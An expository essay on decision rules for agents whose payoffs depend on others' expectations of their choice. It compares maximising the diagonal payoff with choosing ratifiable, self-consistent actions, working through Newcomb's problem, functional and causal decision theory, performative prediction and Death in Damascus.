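# Decision rules for agents whose payoffs depend on their own chosen action

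## Payoffs that depend on which action is chosen

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or program, should choose among the actions open to it. In most of its problems, an action affects the agent's payoff only through what the action brings about. In some, the action also affects the payoff because somebody predicted or expected it and responded to that expectation. Philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied such problems, mostly under different names, and two decision rules recur in their work. The first is to work out what the agent would get from each action if others had expected it, and then choose the action with the best result. The second is to choose an action that is still the best one available once others expect it. The two rules can recommend different actions.

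### An ordinary choice

A traveller can take one of three flights, at $290, $340 or $410, and cares only about the price, so a price list is all she needs to choose. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses such a list as its example of the context in which an agent decides. The list is a function that gives a price for each flight. Similarly, a payoff function gives a number, the payoff, for each action the agent could take, and higher is better. For the traveller, the payoff is the price with a minus sign. Argmax takes in the whole payoff function and returns an action with the highest payoff, here the $290 flight, while max returns the highest payoff itself.

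The traveller's fare depends on which flight she chooses. She can still read the list of fares before she knows which flight she will take, because it has an entry for every flight, including the two she will not take.

If f(a) is the payoff of action a, the ordinary problem is to find the argmax of f(a). MIRI, an institute that works on the theory of AI agents, points out that this formula assumes one can disentangle things well enough to see outcomes as a function of actions. The price list, which gives one number per flight, meets this assumption. But suppose the airline guessed this morning which flight she would want and raised that fare. Each flight would then have two possible prices, a higher one if the airline had guessed that flight and a lower one if it had guessed another, so the list would no longer describe her situation.

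### A second place in the payoff

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example involving self-driving cars. Suppose a manufacturer tests a car by choosing at random, each day, between a careful and an aggressive style of driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car has that day, so they behave the same way around it. Careful driving presumably does better, since the drop in accidents outweighs the longer trips. Now suppose the manufacturer sells the car widely and has it always drive carefully. Other drivers learn this and cut it off or deny it right of way, so trips become much longer and some of the safety gain disappears. The test didn't reveal this because other drivers expected a mixture of styles during it.

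To keep these apart, the payoff needs two places. V(a, e) is the payoff from doing a when e is the action, or mixture of actions, that others expected. The test compared V(careful, e) with V(aggressive, e) for one and the same e, while the customers get V(careful, careful). Whenever the expectation is correct, the same action stands in both places, and the payoff becomes a function of the action alone:

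W(a) = V(a, a).

The diagonal payoff is the payoff from an action that was correctly expected. In a table with actions as rows and expectations as columns, these cases lie along the diagonal.

The expectation that affects the payoff can be the agent's own or someone else's. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that names the fastest route away from a concert. If enough drivers follow the advice, the route jams and is no longer the fastest. The service's action is its forecast, and its payoff also depends on the forecast that the public has heard. In the economic model in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007), the expectation is the agent's own. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 counts $40,000 as a loss, though the same salary would be a gain to someone who expected $30,000.

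An action that maximises V(a, e) while e stays fixed is a best response to e. The best-response function f takes the action others expect and returns the action that is best for the agent given that expectation. Sometimes f returns the expected action unchanged, so that x = f(x), and that action is a fixed point of f. Such an action is a self-consistent choice because, if others expect the agent to take it, the agent can do no better than to take it.

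Philosophers call a self-consistent choice ratifiable, a term that goes back to Richard Jeffrey. He defines a decision as ratifiable if the act it selects comes out best by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on that act (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Economists call such a choice a personal equilibrium. Kőszegi and Rabin apply that idea to choices made when past expectations are already in place. For choices made long before the outcome, which set the expectation as well as the act, they define a separate "choice-acclimating" equilibrium, which maximises the diagonal payoff. In machine learning, the self-consistent choice is a performatively stable model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced this term for a predictive model that is optimal on the data its own use produces. A performatively optimal model does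 best on the diagonal. Machine-learning researchers minimise losses rather than maximise payoffs, but the structure is the same.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing.

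Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that other writers often leave out. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the prediction. The agent has plenty of time to deliberate after the boxes are ready, so its deliberation has no causal effect on their contents. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus on what the agent should do.

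Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and taking the second box adds 5.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

In each column, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. Two-boxing is therefore the best response whichever action the predictor expects, and it is the only self-consistent choice. One-boxing is not self-consistent because an agent expected to one-box could take both boxes and get 15 instead of 10.

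The diagonal payoffs give the opposite ranking. W(one-boxing) is 10 and W(two-boxing) is 5, so an agent that maximises the diagonal payoff takes one box. An agent gets the largest payoff in the table, 15, by taking both boxes when the predictor expected one, which cannot happen if the predictor is always right.

In general, a self-consistent choice also lies on the diagonal, so its payoff can never exceed the diagonal maximum. Kehrenberg and colleagues state the corresponding inequality for losses. They add that the best point on the diagonal may not be self-consistent, and that a self-consistent point may be far from the best. If expectations don't affect payoffs, both columns of the table are identical and the two points must coincide, as with the traveller's price list. Perdomo and colleagues observe the same for models whose use leaves the data unchanged.

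### Choosing with probabilities

An agent can also leave its action to chance. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Newcomb's problem has only one situation and two actions, so a single number describes the policy: the probability p of one-boxing. Let q be the probability of one-boxing that the predictor expected. In the version of Bell and colleagues, the opaque box then holds 10 with probability q. One-boxing pays 10q on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10q, so the policy as a whole pays

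V(p, q) = p × 10q + (1 − p)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 10q − 5p.

The formula shows the action counting twice. With q fixed, every increase in p lowers the payoff, because the agent more often leaves the 5 behind. The best response to any expectation is p = 0, and the only self-consistent policy is still to take both boxes for certain. If the predictor reads p correctly, however, q equals p and the payoff is

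W(p) = 5 + 10p − 5p = 5 + 5p.

Raising p by 0.1 now lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 directly and raises it by 1 through the prediction, a net gain of 0.5. The payoff rises from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, so the best policy is to one-box with certainty.

Here the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of each random draw. Bell and colleagues contrast this with most versions of the problem, in which the predictor forecasts the act itself and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can at least act pseudo-randomly and anyone with the source code may be able to work out the probabilities.

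A less accurate predictor weakens the link between p and q. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models a predictor whose accuracy α ranges from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1, and which predicts one-boxing with probability q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Substituting this into the payoff formula above gives 15 − 10α + (20α − 15)p, which rises with p only if α exceeds 0.75. Below that accuracy, an agent that takes the predictor's response into account also does best by taking both boxes, so the two rules agree. At α = 0.5, the agent gets 10 on average for two-boxing and 5 for one-boxing.

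The threshold depends on the stakes. With Nozick's original amounts, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A predictor slightly better than chance is therefore enough to make the two rules recommend different actions, and Neal uses this to construct versions of the problem that could be run with present-day technology.

### Must the agent know its choice first?

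The decision seems circular, because an agent whose payoff depends on its choice would have to know that choice before making it. What the agent should do depends on what is in the opaque box, which depends on the prediction, which matches what the agent will do. An economics course at Columbia University presents the same difficulty with a job offer, where my expectations depend on whether I take the job, and whether I take it depends on my expectations.

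Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent can have beliefs about its own choice while it is still deliberating. Isaac Levi held that it cannot, and that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A diner who is still deciding about wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. Someone weighing offers from two universities can think she is more likely to accept one of them after its dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even though she is still deliberating. Hájek also argues that Levi's view would rule out beliefs about more than one's own choice. A person who believes that her twin will choose as she does could not assign a probability to the twin's choice, and an agent facing a predictor it fully trusts could have no opinion about what is in the opaque box.

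Hájek's examples are persuasive, but they show only that an agent may forecast its own choice. The meaning of "depends" determines whether it must. The word can refer to self-reference in the payoff, a fixed-point equation, or recursion in a program.

Self-reference is the mildest kind of dependence. In the diagonal payoff W(a) = V(a, a), the action a is a variable that fills both places in V. Substituting one-boxing gives 10 and substituting two-boxing gives 5, and neither calculation uses any information about which action the agent will take. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a decision procedure that works this way. For each action, the agent constructs a hypothetical model of the world in which it takes that action, and it then takes the action whose model has the highest value. The agent's model of the world includes a variable for the output of its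 own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference "harmless", since the agent can have the variable without knowing its value.

A fixed-point equation has the unknown on both sides, as in x = f(x), and may have one solution, several or none. Every number is a fixed point of f(x) = x, only 0 is a fixed point of f(x) = −x, and f(x) = x + 1 has no fixed point. Hedges and colleagues use the first two functions to show how finding fixed points differs from maximising. Both functions can produce every real number, yet their fixed points differ, because fixed points depend on which input leads to which output, while a function's maximum depends only on which outputs are possible.

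The two rules also differ in how much work it takes to check an answer. Verifying that two-boxing is self-consistent requires only the column of the table in which the predictor expected two-boxing, where 5 is greater than 0. Verifying that one-boxing has the highest diagonal payoff requires comparing its diagonal entry with that of every other action. The difference is trivial with two actions, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it becomes serious for predictive models, where the alternatives are all the model's possible parameter settings. Neither check requires knowing in advance what the agent will do.

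A recursive program calls itself while it runs, which works as long as the chain of calls ends. For example, a program can compute 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by multiplying 5 by its own result for 4, and so on down, because it stops when it reaches 1. The forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code S and a record of its memories and sensory data, and having to choose an output. The post rules out "Run S" as an account of how to choose. If the first line of S were an instruction to run S on the same data, the second copy would start a third, and so on, and no copy would ever reach its second line. A program that substitutes each action into W(a) and compares the results contains no instruction to run itself.

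## Maximising over actions without predicting oneself

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that maximises the diagonal payoff takes one box, and it needs no forecast of its own choice to get there. The reason is that argmax takes a whole function as its input. In the expression

argmax over a of W(a)

the letter a does not stand for the action that the agent will take. It marks the place in W where each candidate action goes. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, point out that the name of such a variable is irrelevant. The maximum of f(x) over all x is the same number as the maximum of f(y) over all y, just as an integral keeps its value when one renames the variable of integration. The agent therefore has no "value of a" to find out before it starts. Its actual choice appears only at the end, as the result.

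### Two programs

A short program can maximise the diagonal payoff over any list of actions.

```
choose(V, actions):
    best = the first action in the list
    for each a in actions:
        if V(a, a) > V(best, best):
            best = a
    return best
```

The variable "best" holds the leading candidate so far, not a forecast of what the agent will choose. The loop runs once for each action and then stops, provided that V returns a number each time, as it does when V is a table of payoffs. That condition could fail if V used a predictor that runs the agent's own program, a problem that arises with agents that simulate one another.

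A naive agent might instead try to establish what it is going to do and then look for the best reply.

```
choose_naively(V, actions):
    e = choose_naively(V, actions)
    return the action a for which V(a, e) is highest
```

The first line starts another copy of the program, which sets off the same endless chain as the instruction "Run S".

The naive agent's problem can still have an answer despite the chain. If the first line returned some action e, the second line would return a best response to e. Both are outputs of the same program on the same input, so e would have to be a best response to itself, or a self-consistent choice. Two-boxing is such a choice in Newcomb's problem, but the naive program cannot reach it.

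Both decision rules use argmax, but they give it different functions. The diagonal rule returns

argmax over a of V(a, a),

where the candidate fills both places and nothing remains unknown. A self-consistent choice e has to satisfy

e = argmax over a of V(a, e),

where e stays fixed while a varies, and must then turn out to equal the result. (If several actions tie, e only has to be one of them.) That is a fixed-point equation. Game theorists define a Nash equilibrium between two players in the same way. As Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, shows, it consists of two argmaxes side by side, each applied to a payoff function in which the other player's action is fixed.

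Programmers can use the placeholder idea even when the rest of a program depends on a choice it has not yet made. Plotkin and Xie (2025) describe a programming language built for this in *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)*. In one example, a program chooses between True and False, sets a number i to 1 for True or 2 for False, and records a loss of 2i. When the program reaches the choice, the language represents the loss from the rest of the program as a function of that choice. A separate piece of code, the handler, tries True in this function and gets a loss of 2, tries False and gets 4, and then resumes the program with True. Plotkin and Xie also prove that programs in part of their language always terminate if the operations form a hierarchy without loops.

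### Argmax as a selection function

Computer scientists describe a function by its type, meaning what goes in and what comes out. A payoff function has the type A → R, because it takes an action from the set A and returns a real number. Argmax takes a payoff function and returns an action, so its type is

(A → R) → A.

Max has the type (A → R) → R, and argmax has the type (A → R) → A. Hedges and colleagues call any function of argmax's type a selection function and use it as a general model of an agent. The agent's chosen action is only the output of this function, so the input doesn't have to include it.

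Maximising is one of many selection functions. Another turns a price list into a choice by always picking the second most expensive wine, and another picks the outcome closest to the average. Because several actions can be equally good, Hedges and colleagues usually let a selection function return a set of actions.

Hedges and colleagues also apply the framework to an agent with a different goal. Three judges each vote for contestant A or contestant B, and one cares only about voting for the winner. They call this judge Keynesian, after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. Given the other two votes, the voting rule defines a function p from this judge's vote to the winner. The judge wants a vote x with p(x) = x, which is a fixed point of p.

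| Voting rule | Other two votes | Winner if the judge votes A | Winner if the judge votes B | Votes that match the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | A and A | A | A | A |
| Most votes wins | A and B | A | B | A or B |
| Fewest votes wins | A and B | B | A | none |

*Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) briefly mentions the case in the last row. Whichever contestant the judge votes for gets a second vote and loses, so the judge can never vote for the winner.

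A maximising agent with a finite list of actions always has a best action, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member. An agent that looks for a fixed point, an input that equals its own output, may not find one, because some functions have none. Of the nⁿ functions from a set of n options to itself, (n − 1)ⁿ have no fixed point. That is a quarter of them for two options and approaches 37% as n grows, so Hedges and colleagues overstate the case for finite sets when they write that most functions have no fixed point. Such functions are still common, and a modeller has to decide what the agent does when it faces one. Hedges and colleagues let it regard every option as equally good.

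An economist can also turn the Keynesian judge into a maximiser by giving each vote a payoff of 1 if it matches the winner and 0 if it doesn't. Argmax then returns the fixed points, or every vote if there are no fixed points, because all votes then tie at 0. This is exactly the completed rule of Hedges and colleagues. They accept that the translation is possible but object that the economist has to work out who wins under each vote before writing down the payoffs, which means doing the judge's reasoning outside the model.

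The translation must also make the judge care about more than who wins the contest. When the other two judges both vote for A, A wins regardless of the third vote, so a judge who cared only about who wins would be indifferent. The Keynesian judge prefers to vote for A, because only that vote matches the winner. Hedges and colleagues call a selection function "closed" if it always treats two actions with the same outcome alike, which is true of argmax but not of the fixed-point rule.

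### A rule that refers to its own output

Functional decision theory, the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, is an argmax whose payoff function mentions the agent's own decision procedure. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E[payoff | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here x is what the agent has observed, P contains its probabilities, G is a graph of which variables depend on which, and E is the average. The "do" operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged.

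The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation with different meanings. On the left, it is the action that the procedure produces. On the right, it is the name of a variable in the agent's model of the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares underline its inputs to mark the difference. The "do" operation sets this variable to each possible value in turn, so the agent never has to look up the real one and avoids the circularity of the naive program.

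They work through Newcomb's problem with Nozick's amounts and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The agent first sets the output of its procedure to one-boxing. Both its act and the prediction depend on that output, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 and the average payoff is $990,000. It then sets the output to two-boxing. The box is now full with probability 0.01, and the average payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The first average is higher, so argmax returns one-boxing.

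Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, applies the same argmax to a different function. Its "do" operation sets the agent's physical act and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the calculated payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent following functional decision theory doesn't use knowledge of what it will choose when it compares actions. The agent may well know in advance that it will one-box, and so be almost certain that the opaque box is full, which seems to be a reason to take both boxes. But when it evaluates two-boxing, it sets the output of its procedure to two-boxing, and in that hypothetical the opaque box is probably empty.

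An argmax over actions avoids self-prediction only if the payoff function doesn't depend on self-prediction. Evidential decision theory scores an action by the average payoff conditional on the agent's taking it, and a conditional probability is undefined if the condition has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have the evidential formula skip any action that the agent is certain it won't take. An agent certain that it will pick up a $1 bill rather than a $100 bill never considers the $100 and takes the $1.

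There is a second worry about the rule's self-reference, which concerns size. The agent's model has to describe the agent, the agent contains the model, and so the description would seem to need a description inside it, and another inside that. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that one can write a program that has access to its own complete text and can use that text in any computation. The technique is called quining, and an English sentence shows how it works:

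Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence again. The sentence is finite because it contains its text only twice, once as an instruction and once as material for that instruction. A program can do the same with its code.

The theorem gives the program its own text, but not the result of running it. The text is enough to define a variable for the program's output, just as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the addition. The naive program gets into trouble because it runs the copy. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can call the self-reference "harmless", though the word applies only to the reference itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that they don't explain how to compute what would follow if the procedure returned an output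 that it doesn't actually return, and they list this as an open problem themselves.

### When no action is best

Suppose that an agent has a payoff function and a program that can evaluate it. With infinitely many options, the function may still have no maximum. Newcomb's problem with probabilities provides an example. Let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing, and suppose that the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box only if p is greater than one half. Taking the second box still adds 5. For p above one half, the agent gets

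W(p) = 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p.

For p of one half or less, the opaque box is empty and W(p) = 5(1 − p).

| Probability of one-boxing | Diagonal payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.501 | 12.495 |
| 0.51 | 12.45 |
| 0.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 |

The agent gains by lowering p towards one half, since it then collects the extra 5 more often. But if p reaches one half, the payoff drops from almost 12.5 to 2.5. For every p above one half, a smaller p still above one half does better, so the argmax is empty. This can happen only because the payoff jumps at one half, since a continuous function on the range from 0 to 1, end points included, always has a maximum. If the predictor also filled the box at exactly one half, the best policy would be p = 0.5, with a payoff of 12.5.

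The self-consistency rule does have an answer in this example, p = 0, as in the ordinary problem. This gives a payoff of 5, less than half of what the agent could get with p = 0.51.

A practical remedy is to accept an action that is nearly best. Ghani defines ε-argmax as the selection function that returns every action whose payoff is within ε of the best attainable. With ε = 0.05, any p above 0.5 and up to 0.51 qualifies. Ghani first tried requiring the action, rather than its payoff, to be close to a best one, and found that this version behaved worse mathematically. In the table, p = 0.5 is the worst of the six policies listed even though it is next to excellent ones, which is one reason to be wary of that version.

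Ghani also proves a bound on the loss from using an imperfect payoff function. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε for every action, the action that maximises the estimate has a true payoff at most 2ε below the best, because the estimate can be ε too high for the chosen action and ε too low for the best one. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the diagonal payoffs are 10 and 5, errors of up to 2 in each payoff would not change the choice.

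Unlimited options can cause the same problem without any jump. The forum post *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* discusses an agent that can keep extending its stay in Hell by a day on terms that make each extension worthwhile. If it accepts every offer, it never leaves, so it has to refuse a worthwhile offer at some point. Whenever it stops, stopping later would have been better. The post attributes the problem to the unlimited supply of options rather than to unlimited payoffs. The agent can settle for an option within ε of the best only if the payoffs have an upper limit.

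### Long lists and ties

A finite list of actions always has a best one, but unless the program knows more about the payoff function, it has to evaluate every action to be sure of finding it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that maximising over all possible actions is "not realistic" for an agent with a detailed model of the world. Their preferred version of the theory makes the list longer, because it compares policies that assign an action to every possible observation. With two actions and thirty possible observations, there are 2³⁰ such policies, more than a billion. Yudkowsky and Soares study the ideal case because they expect limited versions of the competing theories to show the same relative strengths and weaknesses, which is plausible, though they don't prove it.

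Plotkin and Xie start from the same limitation, which is that learning and game-playing programs generally cannot find the optimal choice efficiently. Their language therefore lets the programmer replace argmax with another selection method. The replacement can still try out candidates through the placeholder, but it does not have to try all of them.

The agent also needs a list of available actions to maximise over. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that producing this list is less trivial than it seems, because a deterministic program will take exactly one action and it is unclear which others it "could have taken".

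When several actions are equally good, the program "choose" returns the earliest, because it replaces its current best action only when a later one is strictly better. If the comparison were "at least as good", it would return the last. For an ordinary choice, this makes no difference to the payoff. Ties also occur in Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. At a certain level of accuracy, every probability of one-boxing gives the same payoff, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* confirms for the payoffs it uses.

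A tie can matter when someone has to anticipate how the agent will break it. Suppose two friends want to meet for lunch at one of two restaurants and like both equally. The diagonal payoffs are equal, so argmax returns both restaurants. If one friend goes to the first on the list and the other expects her at the last, they miss each other even though each has picked a maximum. The diagonal payoff assumes that the other friend's expectation is correct, which here is possible only if he takes her tie-breaking rule into account.

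### Leaving out the mixtures

A program can return only the options on its list. If the list for the discontinuous problem contains just one-boxing and two-boxing, a maximum exists, and the agent one-boxes for a payoff of 10. But it cannot choose the policies with p just above 0.5, which pay almost 12.5.

Maximising over single actions can lose the entire achievable payoff. Suppose a smuggler chooses between a north and a south border crossing, and earns 10 if no inspector is there and 0 otherwise. The inspector knows the smuggler's probabilities, but not the result of any random draw, and waits at the more likely crossing. A smuggler who always uses the same crossing always meets the inspector, so argmax over the two single actions gives a tie at 0. A smuggler who uses the north crossing with probability p earns on average 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, which reaches its maximum of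 5 at p = 0.5.

The remedy is to maximise over policies that assign probabilities to actions. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* do this and reach optimal behaviour in several problems with predictors, some of which require a mixture. However, the agent must then choose from a continuous range of probabilities instead of a list of two actions, so it can no longer check the options one by one, and a discontinuity can again leave it without a maximum. Mixing also helps only if the predictor can't foresee the random draw, since an inspector who could foresee it would be at the right crossing every time.

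### Payoffs that depend on the reasoning

A payoff function gives one number for each action. No such function exists if two agents can take the same action in the same situation and receive different amounts because they chose it in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor that rewards exactly those agents that follow the rule. An agent that picks the same action for another reason gets nothing. W(a) then has no definite value, and the agent can't work out how to earn the reward by maximising over actions.

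Such cases can arise without a mind reader. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, in a setting where some actions take more computation than others. Evaluating a long list of possible actions could itself harm such an agent, and a table of actions and payoffs omits that harm.

Some problems reward an agent for reasoning in a particular way. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude these by limiting their claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds to how many boxes the agent will take, not to its reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory does best in every problem, and they have no exact definition of fairness.

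One of their own examples shows why a definition is hard to find. Someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The original agent always matches its copy, so its payoff is always on the diagonal of the table and it is punished whatever it does. For an agent of another kind, the copy's action doesn't vary with its own, so it can compare the payoffs in a single column and pick an action that escapes punishment. Each agent has a well-defined payoff for every action, but the two payoff functions differ, so the second agent's success is not evidence that its decision rule is better.

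When rewards depend on an agent's reasoning, one can still maximise by choosing a whole decision procedure. A designer or teacher can do this, though an agent in the middle of a decision usually cannot. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) compares decision theories in a similar way, by how well people would do if an intervention such as education made a whole population follow one of them. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is Sjölander's own, which tells each agent to maximise a subjective model of its own counterfactual payoff.

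## Requiring a choice to be best once it is expected

Maximising the diagonal payoff can lead an agent to a decision it has reason to change as soon as it has decided, such as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The fixed-point rule excludes such decisions. Jeffrey proposed the rule as a requirement on rational choice in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). In *Ratifiability and stability* (2012), Rabinowicz describes it as a maxim to make decisions that one can ratify after making them.

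### Jeffrey's reason for the rule

Jeffrey's original 1965 theory, evidential decision theory, rates an act by how good the news would be that the agent performs it. The theory does not mention causes, which Jeffrey considered one of its main virtues, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*.

Newcomb's problem turned this virtue into a difficulty. One-boxing is good news because it indicates that the opaque box is full, but it doesn't fill the box. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, recounts that such examples convinced Jeffrey that the act with the best news value is not always the right choice. Jeffrey wanted his theory to reject one-boxing without adding causes to the theory. He therefore required an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it is still best by the probabilities the agent would have after deciding on it. Two-boxing passes this test,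 but one-boxing fails because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more by the probabilities of an agent who has decided to one-box.

Skyrms gives the test an exact form. In the two-place notation, an action a is ratifiable if

V(a, a) ≥ V(b, a) for every available action b.

If the predictor is fallible, the second place holds the probabilities the agent would give to each prediction after deciding on a. The left side is the diagonal payoff, which is also the value Jeffrey's theory gives to a. The right side has no counterpart in that theory, because the agent must replace a with b while holding the prediction fixed. Skyrms points out that one must first separate the acts from the states of the world they cannot influence, which takes causal judgement. The test therefore gives the answer Jeffrey wanted, but it relies on the causal notions he hoped to avoid.

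Jeffrey later argued in *Decision* that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because it gives the agent too much information. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor correctly foresees 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and also that 90% of those predicted to one-box actually do so. Together, these figures fix the agent's probability of one-boxing at one in twelve, which leaves nothing to deliberate about. The argument works against versions that include all these figures. But the problem can be stated with only the predictor's success rates for one-boxers and two-boxers, and Jeffrey accepts that an ordinary decision problem contains information of that kind.

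### The route from causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists also arrived at this test. *Can you control the past?* gives an example in which the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the opaque box is full. The agent keeps this probability fixed while it compares its options, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. The essay notes that the theory is ambiguous here. An agent about to two-box has learned something about the prediction, so perhaps it should revise the 1%, recalculate, and act only if the new calculation supports the same choice. This revision makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any probability.

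In other problems, the evidence provided by the agent's own choice matters a great deal. Schwarz describes a white box that the agent thinks is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar. Its average value is $500,000.50, far more than the black box beside it could hold. But deciding on the white box is strong evidence that a predictor has put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black box. An agent that ignores this evidence takes the white box and gets one dollar. Schwarz reports that a popular response in the early 1980s was to add a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory.

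*Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (Harper, 1986) defends a rule of this kind, under which the agent chooses the ratifiable act with the highest expected payoff given its present beliefs. Harper admits that the rule is radical, since it can reject the act that looks best by those beliefs. He defends it by arguing that committing to an unratifiable act produces evidence that the commitment is irrational.

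Skyrms derives the test from self-knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, update its beliefs, and choose the act with the highest payoff, and also knows how it would break ties. Any act it might choose is best given each piece of information that would lead to that choice. The act is therefore also best given only that one of those pieces arrived, which for this agent is the same as supposing that it chooses the act. So the agent can be sure in advance that it will choose a ratifiable act. Skyrms adds that an agent cannot have all this self-knowledge in a problem where no act is ratifiable.

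### Death in Damascus

The standard problem of that kind comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus and is told that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the city he is in.

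Bell and colleagues give survival a payoff of 10 and death a payoff of 0. A man who is certain to go to Aleppo will meet Death there and would do better to stay in Damascus. If he is certain to stay, he would do better to leave, so neither action is self-consistent.

Let p be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo and q the value of p that Death expected. As in the version of Newcomb's problem with probabilities, Death knows the man's probabilities but cannot foresee a random draw, so Death goes to Aleppo with probability q. The man's expected payoff is then 10(1 − q) in Aleppo and 10q in Damascus. His best response is to stay in Damascus if q is above one half and to go to Aleppo if it is below. If q is one half, both cities have an expected payoff of 5, so every p is a best response, including one half. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the only self-consistent policy. It also maximises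 the diagonal payoff, 20q − 20q².

Skyrms warns that an agent might lose more by randomising than it gains, or that a demon might predict the result of the toss. In either case, the self-consistent policy may no longer exist.

In an asymmetric version, which Bell and colleagues also use, the man gets 5 instead of 0 if Death meets him in Aleppo. Aleppo now pays 5q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 5q, while Damascus still pays 10q. These are equal when q = 2/3. The diagonal payoff is

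W(q) = q(10 − 5q) + (1 − q)10q = 20q − 15q².

Its slope, 20 − 30q, is zero at q = 2/3, which is therefore the maximum.

| Probability of Aleppo, correctly expected | Payoff of going to Aleppo | Payoff of staying in Damascus | Diagonal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The two rules agree in both versions because the payoff is 10 both for going to Aleppo when Death expected Damascus and for the reverse. This symmetry means that a small rise in q changes the diagonal payoff equally through the act and through the expectation. At a self-consistent mixture the effect through the act is zero, so the total effect is also zero.

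Without the symmetry, the rules lead to different policies. Suppose the man would much rather survive at home, so that surviving in Damascus is worth 20, surviving in Aleppo is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The self-consistent policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 6.67. If he goes with probability q, the diagonal payoff is 30q(1 − q), which peaks at 7.5 when he tosses a fair coin. But if Death expects a fair coin, staying in Damascus has an expected payoff of 10 and leaving has one of 5, so the man would rather stay than toss the coin.

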